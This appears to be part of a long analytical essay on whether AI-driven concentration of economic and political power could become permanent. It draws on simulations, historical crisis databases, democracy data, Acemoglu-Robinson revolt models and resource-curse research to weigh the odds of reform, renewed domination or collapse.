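The simulation estimates when a few companies would pass 60 percent of economic power, a threshold the author admits is a modelling choice. The page describes that point as an equilibrium with no way out from within, but the simulation does not show that the companies would stay above it.

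The point of no return for workers has a similar problem, because the simulation's page puts it at 5 percent of economic power in one place and 10 percent in another. A basic income in the simulation keeps workers at 8 percent or more, which is enough to keep them above the point of no return if the threshold is 5 percent, but not necessarily if it is 10 percent.

Capture alone doesn't explain the very weak restraint. By default, capture cannot rise above 0.6, so the 0.9 in the table is worse than the base case. At the ceiling of 0.6, restraint below 8 percent requires a policy strength below 20 percent, so laws must be weak even before lobbying has any effect. Delays can explain much of this weakness in the fast scenario, but not all of it in the Davos scenario, where the crisis comes about sixteen years after the start. There, policy presumably stays weak because awareness depends on unemployment,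 which also rises slowly. According to the post, restraint can also turn negative, but the formula allows this only if capture exceeds 1.

The dates depend most on how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up its own development. In the simulation, the leading companies are fairly united and growth is smooth, although the author concedes that rivalry between the United States and China could break this pattern.

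The author's probabilities are also inconsistent unless some of the outcomes overlap, because they add up to between 105 and 115 percent. Besides the 55 to 65 percent for stable autocracy, the author gives about 15 percent to competing autocracies, 10 percent to a sudden rise in awareness, 10 percent to physical limits on AI and 15 percent to early reform.

### How crises can use up the ability to govern

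*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could weaken even if no one lobbies, bribes or misleads its officials. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events more prominent. Governments respond by moving money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and they let AI make more decisions because people seem too slow. Officials then lose the skill to question those decisions, which gives them a reason to delegate even more.

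The model assumes that a government loses up to 8 percent of its capacity to contest AI decisions each year through delegation, in proportion to the share of decisions it delegates, and another 9 percent through disuse. Suppose the council in the imaginary town can review 1,000 benefit decisions a month by hand, gives half of its decisions to the software and stops practising manual review. It loses 13 percent of its capacity a year (half of 8, plus 9), so after ten years it can review about 250 a month. A newly elected council that wanted to replace the company's software would then lack the staff to do it, even if no councillor had ever taken the company's money.

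With both rates at their standard values, Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Other rates give anything from 8 to 50 years but the same endpoint, which Sahoo presents as a sign that the finding is robust. However, the endpoint follows from the equation itself. Capacity can stay level if officials delegate nothing and keep practising, but it can never rise, even if a council hires and trains new reviewers. Any steady delegation must therefore eventually take capacity below whatever limit one chooses.

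Sahoo checks the idea against American federal budgets, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. If one accepts how the paper classifies spending, this would support the claim that prevention does not recover by itself after a crisis. But this evidence involves very little AI. The paper also says that prevention fell from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which is impossible because the government spent trillions of dollars a year.

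The mechanism is still plausible. Sahoo's main remedy, a prevention budget that can't be diverted to emergencies, would be cheaper to try than most proposals about AI and power.

### What people do while this happens

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks such scenarios leave out most of what people would do. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller AI harms build up to a collapse. In both, every feedback makes the harm worse. For example, job losses weaken workers but never lead to a union campaign that slows further losses.

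This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and protest at some length. But they mostly explain why each would fail, so Jedlička is right about the direction of their argument. His point applies only partly to the concentration-risk simulation, which includes public awareness and new laws but no way for capture itself to provoke resistance. Its author concedes that politicians can win support by opposing powerful companies, but doubts they would win in time.

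Jedlička expects organised conflict. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the people at risk now are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers. Their beliefs will matter as much as the facts. A layoff caused by managers' bad planning can still turn people against AI if they blame AI for it, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing.

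Jedlička's historical examples are clearer evidence that people resist than that they succeed. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the British government responded with soldiers and executions. The farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, since many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

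Differences between countries also weaken the case for lasting capture. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent, but the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Jedlička thinks Europe's labour protections could soften the shock and that the Communist Party's control could limit some of the damage in China. If a single large region kept its government answerable to voters, that would disprove the claim that disempowerment will be global.

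That region would still have to survive competition, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that limit AI would fall behind those that do not. The Chinese example also supports the pessimists more than Jedlička allows, because a party that cannot lose power gives people no way to correct it, even if it protects them from unemployment.

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", in which people expect AI to reach some threshold and react strongly enough to redirect its development, use or regulation before it does. Warnings about the threshold could therefore keep AI from reaching it. In the usual story of a technological singularity, society changes after AI reaches the threshold.

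The concentration-risk argument depends on people noticing the danger only as they lose their jobs. If they act on a forecast instead, they can strike while employers still need them. Hollywood's writers did this in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI.

The social singularity is harder to use as a prediction. Jedlička gives no measure of how strong a reaction must be to count, and he thinks such upheavals are very difficult to foresee. If AI development continues unchanged, one can always say it has not happened yet. Polanyi's countermovement has the same problem.

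Jedlička also concedes, despite his title, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He adds that disempowerment could advance quietly for a long time before people revolted, and he warns against assuming that societies will always recover because they often have. He makes a smooth loss of power look unlikely and gives good reason to distrust an estimate as narrow as 55 to 65 percent. But he offers no probability of his own, and some of the futures he describes also end in lasting capture.

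### What each side would have to show

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives pessimists a useful standard to meet. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI doesn't prove either condition, and neither does a failed reform, since Britain's truck laws failed many times before one worked.

Small chances of reversal also add up. If there is a constant 5 percent chance each year that a revolt, a split in the elite or an election breaks the companies' control, capture has only about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years (0.95^50). At 1 percent a year, it has about a 61 percent chance. Pessimists therefore need evidence that the yearly chance would be very low and stay low, even as leaders die and owners fall out with each other. The simulation contains no such evidence. It would be some evidence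 if a large majority in a country repeatedly voted for reform and the companies kept control each time without needing many people's cooperation.

Their critics need to name a specific form of resistance that would still work when the elite can do without most people's labour, and explain why surveillance would not stop it. If they rely on early action, they also need to show that laws passed while workers still have power would stay in force after workers lose it. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, suggests some safeguards that would not depend on strikes. A government's AI could need approval from several independent people before taking any drastic action, and it could answer to the law instead of to one leader. Engineers and lawyers could partly test in advance whether a leader could remove such safeguards.

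As a simpler test, the imaginary town's council could pay benefits and review claims without the company's software for one month each year. If it managed this, the town would still have a realistic way out of its dependence on the company. If the company's allies on the council kept cancelling the exercise, residents would have reason to suspect them of protecting that dependence.

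## How often past crises ended in reform, renewed domination or collapse

A forecast that AI companies will keep control for 50 years, or that voters will restrain them within ten, depends partly on what societies usually do under severe strain. Forecasters can start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that ended in a particular way, and then adjust it for what they know about a country. CrisisDB is the largest attempt to supply base rates for societies in crisis. Based on its figures, neither reform nor collapse appears to have been the usual result.

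### How a crisis gets into the database

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) describe 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. They built CrisisDB because most theories about crises rest on a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome. Historians suggested the cases, according to a preprint with the same title (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024). Collapse researcher Florian Jehn writes in a summary of the preprint, *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), that the team started with 250 cases and dropped 82 because too little information about them had survived.

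In CrisisDB, a crisis is a period in which unrest, failing institutions or political instability seemed to be increasing compared with roughly the previous 50 years. A period counts whether or not disaster followed, so the database includes both the French Revolution and Japan's Meiji Restoration, which modernised the country with far fewer deaths. Researchers can therefore use it to try to estimate how often societies under strain avoided collapse, which they couldn't do from a list of collapses alone.

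CrisisDB is part of Seshat, a databank of past societies. Each crisis record has 15 entries for harms, ranging from population loss to the assassination of a ruler, and six for reforms to the constitution, labour, unfree labour, voting rights, public goods and religion. Coders mark each entry as present, absent or unknown, and note when they inferred the answer. A crisis's severity score is its number of harms. The scores below count inferred harms as present and unknown ones as zero.

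| Crisis | Harms recorded | Score | Reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahokia, 1200–1250 | Population decline, population collapse | 2 | None |
| Monte Albán, 900–1000 | Fragmentation, long duration | 2 | Unknown |
| Western Han China, 11 BCE–9 CE | Elites losing their status, uprising, assassination | 3 | None |
| Teotihuacan, 500–600 | Population decline, civil war, long duration | 3 | Unknown |
| Classic Maya, 800–900 | Population decline, population collapse, epidemic, fragmentation, loss of the capital, long duration | 6 | Unknown |

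People abandoned Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, and it stayed empty for centuries. In China, the regent Wang Mang poisoned the emperor and eventually took the throne, but the government went on working. China's crisis still scores higher than Cahokia's, because the score measures how many kinds of harm occurred, not how bad each one was.

### Civil war was common and reform was not

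According to FJehn, no reform followed in the large majority of crises, about half involved a civil war, and about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than two centuries. These figures describe the preprint, so the published ones may differ slightly. The published abstract gives no percentages but also describes the consequences as widely varied and largely unpredictable, and Hoyer and colleagues conclude that there was no typical crisis.

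Five percent of 168 is only about eight cases, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as a collapse. The relevant outcome in Seshat is "Population Collapse". Coders marked it absent for Teotihuacan, even though the description in the same record mentions the city's "eventual" collapse. They also marked it absent for Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico. Its state broke up into 15 to 20 smaller ones that often fought each other, while the valley's population rose to its highest level yet. Monte Albán would probably count as a collapse if the definition included the loss of central government.

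A broader definition of collapse produces a much higher rate. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) cites figures from Turchin's work in which 75 percent of crises led to a revolution, a civil war or both, and 60 percent ended the state through conquest or disintegration. The figures probably come from an earlier and smaller sample, since the website Human Journey says Turchin had found patterns in roughly 100 cases. Historians tend to study the most dramatic crises first, so the early cases may also have been worse than average. But the definition matters more, because a conquest can end a state without changing most people's lives much.

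A society can suffer severe damage without collapsing or reforming, as the Ottoman Empire did. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes how drought, famine, disease and rebellion killed or displaced half the population in parts of the empire between the 1580s and the 1630s. The government suppressed the rebels, and the empire, which had kept up its waterworks and its system for distributing food to people in need, lasted until 1922. State granaries likewise helped China's Qing dynasty survive several natural disasters early on, but corruption and neglect had weakened the granaries by the nineteenth century. When comparable disasters struck again, the dynasty faced the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history.

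CrisisDB has no entry for renewed domination, so we can't count such cases directly. It was probably the most common result, because most crises brought neither reform nor population collapse. Hoyer and colleagues write that rulers more often "double-down" on the existing system than change it. Much the same hierarchy often survived with different people at the top. According to Dissident Voice, members of the elite became commoners in nearly two-thirds of crises, and their enemies tried to exterminate them in about a sixth.

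### Revolutions and reforms

Reform followed 65 percent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 percent of those that did not. FJehn does not say how common revolutions were. Reform followed about 31 percent of all crises if one in five included a revolution, or about 37 percent if one in three did.

The gap between 65 and 23 percent is large, but revolutions may not have caused it. The database defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government by mass mobilisation and create new political institutions. If the attempt succeeds and the winners write a constitution, the same events can count as both a revolution and a reform. Recent, well-documented societies are also more likely to have records of both. A government weak enough to face a revolution may also have been weak enough to grant reforms without one.

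The 23 percent is the more relevant figure for course correction, because course correction requires the state to keep working. But it includes any recorded reform, however small or brief, so a reform could be included without halving the harm or lasting 25 years.

The figure could also be too low, because the data on some early societies has large gaps. Coders marked all six types of reform as unknown in seven of the first nine entries in Seshat's list of crises. Most of the nine are early American societies that left few or no written records, so they aren't representative of the whole database. But if the analysis treated unknown reforms as absent, it would have undercounted reform in the societies that left the least evidence.

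The dates chosen for a crisis can also affect whether reforms are counted. The database records no reform for the Western Han, whose entry ends in 9 CE. That year, Wang Mang ordered the redistribution of land and banned the slave trade, but he withdrew both measures three years later. A coder who extended the period slightly would have to decide whether three years of reform should count. Hoyer and colleagues' 2023 paper dates England's Chartist crisis from 1838 to 1857, while their later study of averted crises dates it from 1819 to 1867, according to Jehn's summary in Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025). Only the longer period includes the voting reforms of 1832 and 1867.

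The preprint also found more reform in smaller states with simpler administrations, and in states where power was divided between separate hierarchies, such as an army or a church outside the civil service. FJehn suggests that a highly specialised bureaucracy makes new policies harder to introduce. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) conflicts somewhat with this, because it advises governments to expand their fiscal and bureaucratic capacity. Both can be right if governments need enough staff to carry out a reform but not so many departments that any of them can block it. In the imaginary town, the banks, employers and council were separate centres of power until they all bought the same software, which made reform less likely if separate hierarchies did help it.

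### Whether a disaster wakes people up

Worse crises were no more likely than milder ones to bring reform, and the same was true among crises that included a revolution. This weakens the case for expecting a sufficiently bad AI disaster to force governments to act.

The Black Death is a good example because the same disease struck societies with very different rulers. FJehn contrasts England, where workers gained rights and a larger share of the wealth, with Egypt, where the government mostly responded with repression. English workers made these gains even though Parliament tried to hold wages down by law from 1351. So many workers had died that employers broke the law to hire the survivors.

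The finding is weaker than it first appears, partly because the severity score is crude. The score would rank the usurpation in China above the end of Cahokia. A better measure of suffering might show a link that this one misses.

A second difficulty is that severity and reform affect each other. Suppose one government reforms after a few riots and so avoids a civil war, while another refuses to reform and ends up in one. A third reforms after a disastrous war discredits its generals. The first two cases make reform look more common in mild crises, while the third makes it look more common in severe ones. Together, such cases could show no correlation between severity and reform, even if disasters sometimes do bring reform.

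CrisisDB also contains only societies that were already under unusual stress, so it can show whether worse crises bring more reform than milder ones, but not whether crises bring more reform than ordinary times. Jehn's article for Resilience describes a research review which found that societies usually need a "focussing event", often a disaster, before they act on a long-term risk. The event helps most when experts and journalists are already interested in the problem and can explain what happened. In the four averted crises, too, conditions had to become bad enough for the elite to accept losses.

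Both results could be true if reform requires some visible harm but additional harm does not make it more likely. In that case, the size of an AI disaster may matter less than whether a credible explanation and a workable law already exist when it happens.

### Scheidel's violent levellers

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from one of four causes: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions that seized property, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. He argues that peaceful reform, economic growth and education did much less to reduce it.

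The causes work in different ways. In a mass war, governments tax the rich heavily, while bombing and inflation destroy their capital. In Japan, the top 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. Communist revolutions took land and businesses from their owners and killed millions in the process. When a state collapses, the rich lose most because they depend on it for offices, contracts and protection. Epidemics raise wages and lower rents, as the Black Death did.

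Scheidel's many cases make this argument hard to dismiss, but violence clearly isn't enough to reduce inequality. The American Civil War ruined many slaveholders while Northern businessmen made new fortunes. In northern Italy, inequality fell after the Black Death but not after the plague of 1630, which killed perhaps a third of the region's people. By then, wealthy families had learnt to use inheritance rules to keep their estates together. Elites may also learn to protect themselves from other shocks.

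It is harder to settle whether reducing inequality requires violence. Income inequality fell in most Latin American countries during the 2000s without a major war or revolution, helped by higher minimum wages and cash payments to poor families. Scheidel considers this fall modest and possibly temporary. Sweden became one of the world's most equal countries although it stayed out of both world wars. Scheidel argues that the wars still frightened Swedes into accepting higher taxes and closer cooperation. That may be right, but if a war can reduce inequality in a country that doesn't fight in it, almost any twentieth-century reform fits his theory.

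Even if Scheidel is right about inequality, societies can correct a particular abuse peacefully. Britain ended truck, the payment of wages in goods, and reduced children's factory work during the nineteenth century, while its wealth remained extremely unequal until the First World War. In the imaginary town, a law could make the loans fair and restore the wrongly refused benefits without making the bankers much poorer. Scheidel's evidence is more worrying for people who think a correction would fail unless it also redistributed wealth, since the rich could otherwise buy back their influence.

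### Democracies that turned back

Neither CrisisDB nor Scheidel covers modern democracies in much depth. The best data on them come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that scores countries on elections and civil liberties. Its researchers look for episodes of autocratization, which are substantial declines in those scores, and call an episode a U-turn if a recovery soon follows.

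*When autocratization is reversed*, an article in the journal Democratization, finds that 52 percent of all autocratization episodes since 1900 became U-turns, in which democratization followed. In the last 30 years the figure was 73 percent. Nine in ten U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or improved it. These rates are far more encouraging than any in CrisisDB.

Yet V-Dem also reports that democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome is known, or 84 percent. Both figures can be right because the same episode can count as a breakdown and a U-turn, as can happen when an elected president starts rigging elections in his third year and loses power in his fifth. The 73 percent also includes declines in countries that were not democracies to begin with. Together, the figures suggest that a democracy in serious decline usually stops being one, and that many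 of these countries later recover.

Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary on the European Commission's website for development specialists, says that countries that recover from democratic decline generally stop and reverse it within five years of its start. It also says that when a declining democracy avoids breakdown, the would-be autocrat has typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy. A ruler with good AI advice might make fewer mistakes.

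More than half of democracies (54 percent) have had no episode of decline since 1994, among them Japan, Costa Rica and Switzerland. Most of the hopeful evidence about modern states therefore comes from countries that avoided decline altogether.

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, a 2025 reply in the Journal of Democracy, challenges the optimistic reading by asking how many recoveries last. South Korea, one of the recent U-turns, shows why this is hard to answer. Its Constitutional Court removed a president in 2017 after months of mass protests. In December 2024 another president declared martial law, and parliament overturned it within hours. The episode could be read as a recovery nearly failing after seven years or as passing its hardest test.

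Nearly all of the recent U-turns are too young to judge by the 25-year standard for a lasting correction. The data end in 2023, so only countries that had recovered by 1998 could have met it. If every recovered country had a 4 percent chance each year of a new decline, about 36 percent would get through 25 years without one. With a U-turn rate of 73 percent, about 26 percent of declines would then end in a lasting recovery, which is close to CrisisDB's rate of reform without revolution. The 4 percent is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a high U-turn rate is compatible with a low rate of lasting recovery.

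Democracy scores may miss the kind of capture that matters most to a town's residents. A software company could control the benefits office for decades while elections remained free and newspapers criticised the mayor. The scores would show no decline to reverse, even though residents were losing money.

### From old crises to AI

Missing cases limit how well these rates can be applied to AI. CrisisDB's researchers dropped about a third of their original cases for lack of data, and a society that fell apart completely was probably less likely to leave good records. The collapse rate is 5 percent among the remaining cases, but it would be about 36 percent if all 82 dropped cases were collapses and about 3 percent if none were. The true rate is probably much closer to the low end, since many small or early societies left few records even though they didn't collapse.

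Because of how it defines a crisis, CrisisDB also leaves out societies where an elite controlled the population so well that unrest never increased, and societies where the government fixed a problem before anyone rioted. It therefore misses the most complete cases of lasting capture and some of the most successful corrections, and its data cannot show which group is larger.

It also stops in the early twentieth century, before most countries had universal suffrage or a welfare state. FJehn reports that severe crises were about as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BCE, and that crises of the last thousand years were, if anything, slightly worse than earlier ones. In the preprint, a state's size, its religion and the date of the crisis did little to predict what happened. A forecaster therefore can't improve an estimate much just by choosing the cases most like a modern country.

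A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of lasting correction without a revolution might be 10 to 35 percent. The low end applies if about half of the reforms behind the 23 percent failed to last, and the high end applies if poor records hid many other reforms. A stable democracy with a free press probably belongs towards the top of that range, because V-Dem's figures show that such countries often avoid serious decline in the first place.

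Advanced automation is a reason to change the estimate, but the records can't show by how much. In all 168 crises, rulers depended on other people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. If that dependence was the main reason elites ever accepted reform, the old rates overstate the chance of reform in a country where machines do most of the work. If elites reformed mainly because they feared foreign enemies or each other, the rates could still apply.

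## Whether reform depends on people whose work is needed

If past rulers accepted reform mainly because they depended on other people's work, an elite whose machines do that work may never have to. The economist Daron Acemoglu, co-author of *Power and Progress*, and the political scientist James Robinson developed the best-known formal theory of why elites accept reform. They attribute it to fear of revolt, which overlaps with the need for workers but is not the same.

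### When a revolt would pay

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, divide a society into a rich elite that holds power and citizens who have none. Call the elite's share of income θ, and the share of income that a revolt would destroy μ. If the citizens stay at home, they keep 1 − θ of the income. If they revolt and win, they take everything that survives, which is 1 − μ. A revolt therefore pays when

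1 − μ > 1 − θ, which simplifies to θ > μ.

Suppose a society earns $100, and the elite, a tenth of the population, gets $50. A revolt that destroyed $35 would leave the citizens with $65 instead of $50, so their threat to revolt is credible. A revolt that destroyed $60 would leave them with $40, so the elite could ignore them.

But a revolt that would benefit citizens may still never happen, because each of them would gain from a victory without taking part and would rather leave the danger to others. Rebels often deal with this by rewarding those who join. Vietnam's communists, for example, gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party preferred collective farms. Acemoglu and Robinson describe such methods but then mostly assume that the citizens have managed to organise. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects that we can't infer what a group will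 do from its interests, and North Korea is an awkward case for their theory. One can treat difficulty in organising as a higher μ, as Acemoglu and Robinson loosely do, but then nobody can measure μ until the revolt has happened.

### Why a passing threat wins votes

An elite that fears a revolt can offer money. Suppose it promises to tax all income at 50 percent and share the proceeds equally. The citizens would pay $25 and get back $45, leaving them with $70. That is more than the $65 they would get from a revolt, and the elite would keep $30 instead of losing everything.

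But the elite would not pay until the crowd had gone home. If citizens think there is only a one-in-four chance that the elite will keep its promise, the promise raises their expected income from $50 to $55, and they revolt. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving citizens the vote, which lets them set the tax themselves, next year as well as this year.

This leads to an odd prediction, that citizens are more likely to win the vote if they can threaten revolt only once in a while. They know that any payments will soon stop, so they hold out for votes. Citizens who can threaten revolt nearly all the time can accept the money, because the elite has to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this prediction to explain nineteenth-century Europe. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, and in the 1880s its rulers created a welfare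 state without giving up power. German men over 25 could already vote, but their parliament could not appoint ministers. In Britain and France, where workers were less organised, the elite extended the vote.

British politicians sometimes described their motives in these terms. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, said that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. The Commons agreed to extend it in 1867, after a slump and riots in Hyde Park.

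The theory also fits South Korea and Taiwan, where wages rose without free unions. Around 1950, fear of a communist revolt led South Korea to redistribute half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Neither became a democracy until decades later.

This explanation fits women's suffrage less well. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also helped to extend the vote, especially to women. New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote in 1893, though its members surely did not expect women to overthrow them.

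### What automation does to the calculation

The elite can also use force, which in the model always works but costs the elite part of its income. If force costs 45 percent, the elite in the example keeps $27.50, less than the $30 it would keep in a democracy, so it grants the vote. The table changes the numbers as automation might, but leaves the tax rate at 50 percent and the chance that the elite keeps a promise at one in four.

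| Case | Elite's income | Destroyed by revolt | Cost of force to elite | Citizens get from votes | Citizens get from revolt | Elite's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 | $35 | 45% | $70 | $65 | Grant votes, keep $30 |
| Automated policing | $50 | $35 | 5% | $70 | $65 | Use force, keep $47.50 |
| Automated production | $80 | $35 | 45% | $55 | $65 | Use force, keep $44 |
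| Both, and revolt destroys more | $80 | $85 | 5% | $55 | $15 | Concede nothing, keep $80 |

Rulers who can easily suppress protests by force can stop making concessions, even if the economy still runs on human work. In Romania in December 1989, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the army to stop the protests, but it changed sides. Automated police would largely remove that risk for rulers.

Automated production makes a revolt more tempting because citizens could seize more from the elite, but it also gives the elite more to defend. Votes would no longer satisfy the citizens if the tax were 50 percent. A 70 percent tax would give them $69, which would satisfy them, but it would leave the elite with $31, less than it could keep by force.

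The effect of automation on μ is uncertain. Rebels who seized a cotton mill needed people who could run it, while an automated factory might keep running without them. But the old owners might also disable the factory from another country, which is the assumption behind the $85 in the last case.

The 2000 model also assumes that an elite can't take votes back once it has granted them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) defends this assumption by noting that all 27 countries that one dataset classes as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. But comparing only two dates misses what happened between them. Germany was a democracy in both years but a dictatorship in 1940. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work allows for coups and finds them more likely where inequality is high. An elite that granted votes out of fear might therefore try to take them back once automated policing removed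 that fear.

The citizens' power in these calculations comes from their numbers and their willingness to fight, and nobody goes on strike, so the model doesn't show that leverage depends on labour. Work matters more in a version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses to explain Acemoglu and Robinson's research. There, the elite taxes citizens so heavily that they move into informal work, which is less productive but easier to hide. If 90 citizens could each produce $10 openly but produce $6 informally instead, the society loses $360. Both sides could gain from a deal to keep taxes low, if the elite could be trusted to honour it. But if human work were worth a tenth as much, the deal would save only $36, and the elite would have far less reason to make it.

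### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, such as those that live on oil, are the closest existing test. Many political scientists believe that income from natural resources harms democracy, an effect called the political resource curse. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counts hundreds of studies since 2001, and their findings conflict.

An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) made the main case against this. Haber and Menaldo argued that a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else, so comparing it with a well-governed country is misleading. They instead compared countries with their own past, using records going back to 1800,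 and found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse has existed since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries gained control of oil income that foreign companies had previously taken. This plausibly explains the change, since oil can't free a ruler from needing taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. It also suggests that the effect of AI income on a government would depend on whether the government could tax it. If all of a country's AI profits went abroad, its government would still need taxpayers, though few of them might have much left to tax.

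Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and type of institution. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general resource curse exists but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Their study of Guyana, *Ballots over Barrels*, finds that a recent, huge oil discovery has not transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, by Brooks and Kurtz, reviews work by several researchers, some of whom think oil preserves whatever regime a country already has. Norway fits that view, since it was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

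There is therefore fairly good evidence that rulers who don't need taxpayers can stay in power longer. The evidence that non-tax income destroys established democracies is much weaker.

The Gulf monarchies also show that workers can do essential jobs and still have little leverage if they are easy to replace. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They do most of the work, but they have little power because employers can replace them one by one and the government can deport them. Citizens, whose work these economies need much less, get most of the benefits that oil pays for.

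Rulers also don't need a shortage of workers to feel threatened. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits, but offered no vote for the national government. In the same weeks, Saudi troops entered Bahrain to help its monarchy against protesters. These responses fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model and did not depend on a strike.

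### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the rentier argument to AI. Governments and companies now spend money on education, wages and welfare partly because productive people make them richer. Drago and Laine argue that if AI systems do these people's work, that reason disappears, and powerful actors will stop investing in people who can no longer support themselves. Like gradual disempowerment, this could happen without anyone planning to harm the public.

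In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar future as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences. Carvalho thinks elites might undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. A country's military strength would no longer depend on its population either. But Carvalho suggests that AI companies would still have leverage, because they could cut a country off from their systems, which would be the equivalent of calling a national strike.

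Rulers with oil still need human guards, so AI could make a ruler much less dependent on the public than oil has. But many oil states had weak institutions before the money arrived, while the countries that lead in AI include long-established democracies. The research on oil gives some reason to think democratic institutions would help, but no oil-rich democracy has had to cope with most of its citizens' work losing its value.

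The argument also gives too little weight to how affordable generosity could become. Suppose that keeping every citizen comfortable costs $60 and the elite's income is $50, so it cannot afford to do so. If AI raises that income to $5,000 and the cost stays the same, the elite needs to spend only 1.2 percent of it. A mild conscience or a mild dislike of seeing beggars might then be enough to make it pay.

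Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The people who receive it can't vote in donor countries and seldom do work those countries need. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about 0.33 percent of national income, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. But people may be more generous to their neighbours than to strangers abroad.

### Scarce workers in England and Egypt

Being needed does not seem to guarantee that workers gain, even when they become scarce. The Black Death made workers scarce in both England and Egypt from the late 1340s, but in the usual account only English workers gained.

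Borsch (2004), in *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch*, attributes the difference to how well landlords cooperated. English landlords did not cooperate for long, because a lord with unharvested fields could save his crop by paying more than his neighbour. Wages rose, and rents and grain prices fell.

Egypt's landlords held scattered estates that they often exchanged and could not leave to their children, and they dealt with the villages through a bureaucracy. Borsch argues that these arrangements let them act together and crush demands for lower rents. They gained little from it, as peasants fled to the cities, the irrigation system decayed, and farm revenue fell from about 9 million dinars to little more than 1 million over a century and a half.

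Egyptian wages also rose at first, for both skilled and unskilled workers, according to Pamuk (2020) in *Economic Impact and Consequences of the Plagues on the Medieval Middle East*, which makes the contrast less clear. The pay of unskilled workers in Cairo then declined somewhat over the following century. The fuller study behind that summary, Pamuk and Shatzmiller's *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, finds that wages stayed above bare subsistence for most of the medieval period. Pamuk and Borsch may disagree partly because Pamuk's wages come from the city, while Borsch's account is mainly about peasants.

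Egypt's population kept falling until the end of the fifteenth century, making workers scarcer, yet pay in Cairo declined. One explanation is the power of landlords. Another, which Pamuk also takes from Borsch's research, is that too few people remained to maintain the canals, so each worker produced less. If that was the main cause, the shortage that made Egyptian workers so needed also helped lower their pay.

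*The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a research review, finds that the rise in incomes lasted only in some parts of Europe.

Scarcity seems to help workers most when employers have to compete for them. Employers in the imaginary town could avoid competing without meeting, because the same software sets all their wage offers. A shortage of nurses might then barely raise nurses' pay. The success of Egypt's landlords ruined their own estates, a penalty that an elite with machines might escape.

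### Protection for people with little leverage

The British Parliament voted in 1833 to free about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean. They had no vote and no wages to bargain over, but planters badly needed their work. Slavery is therefore better evidence that being needed doesn't protect people. It is weaker evidence that people can win protection without being needed, because the people freed in 1833 were still doing work that planters relied on.

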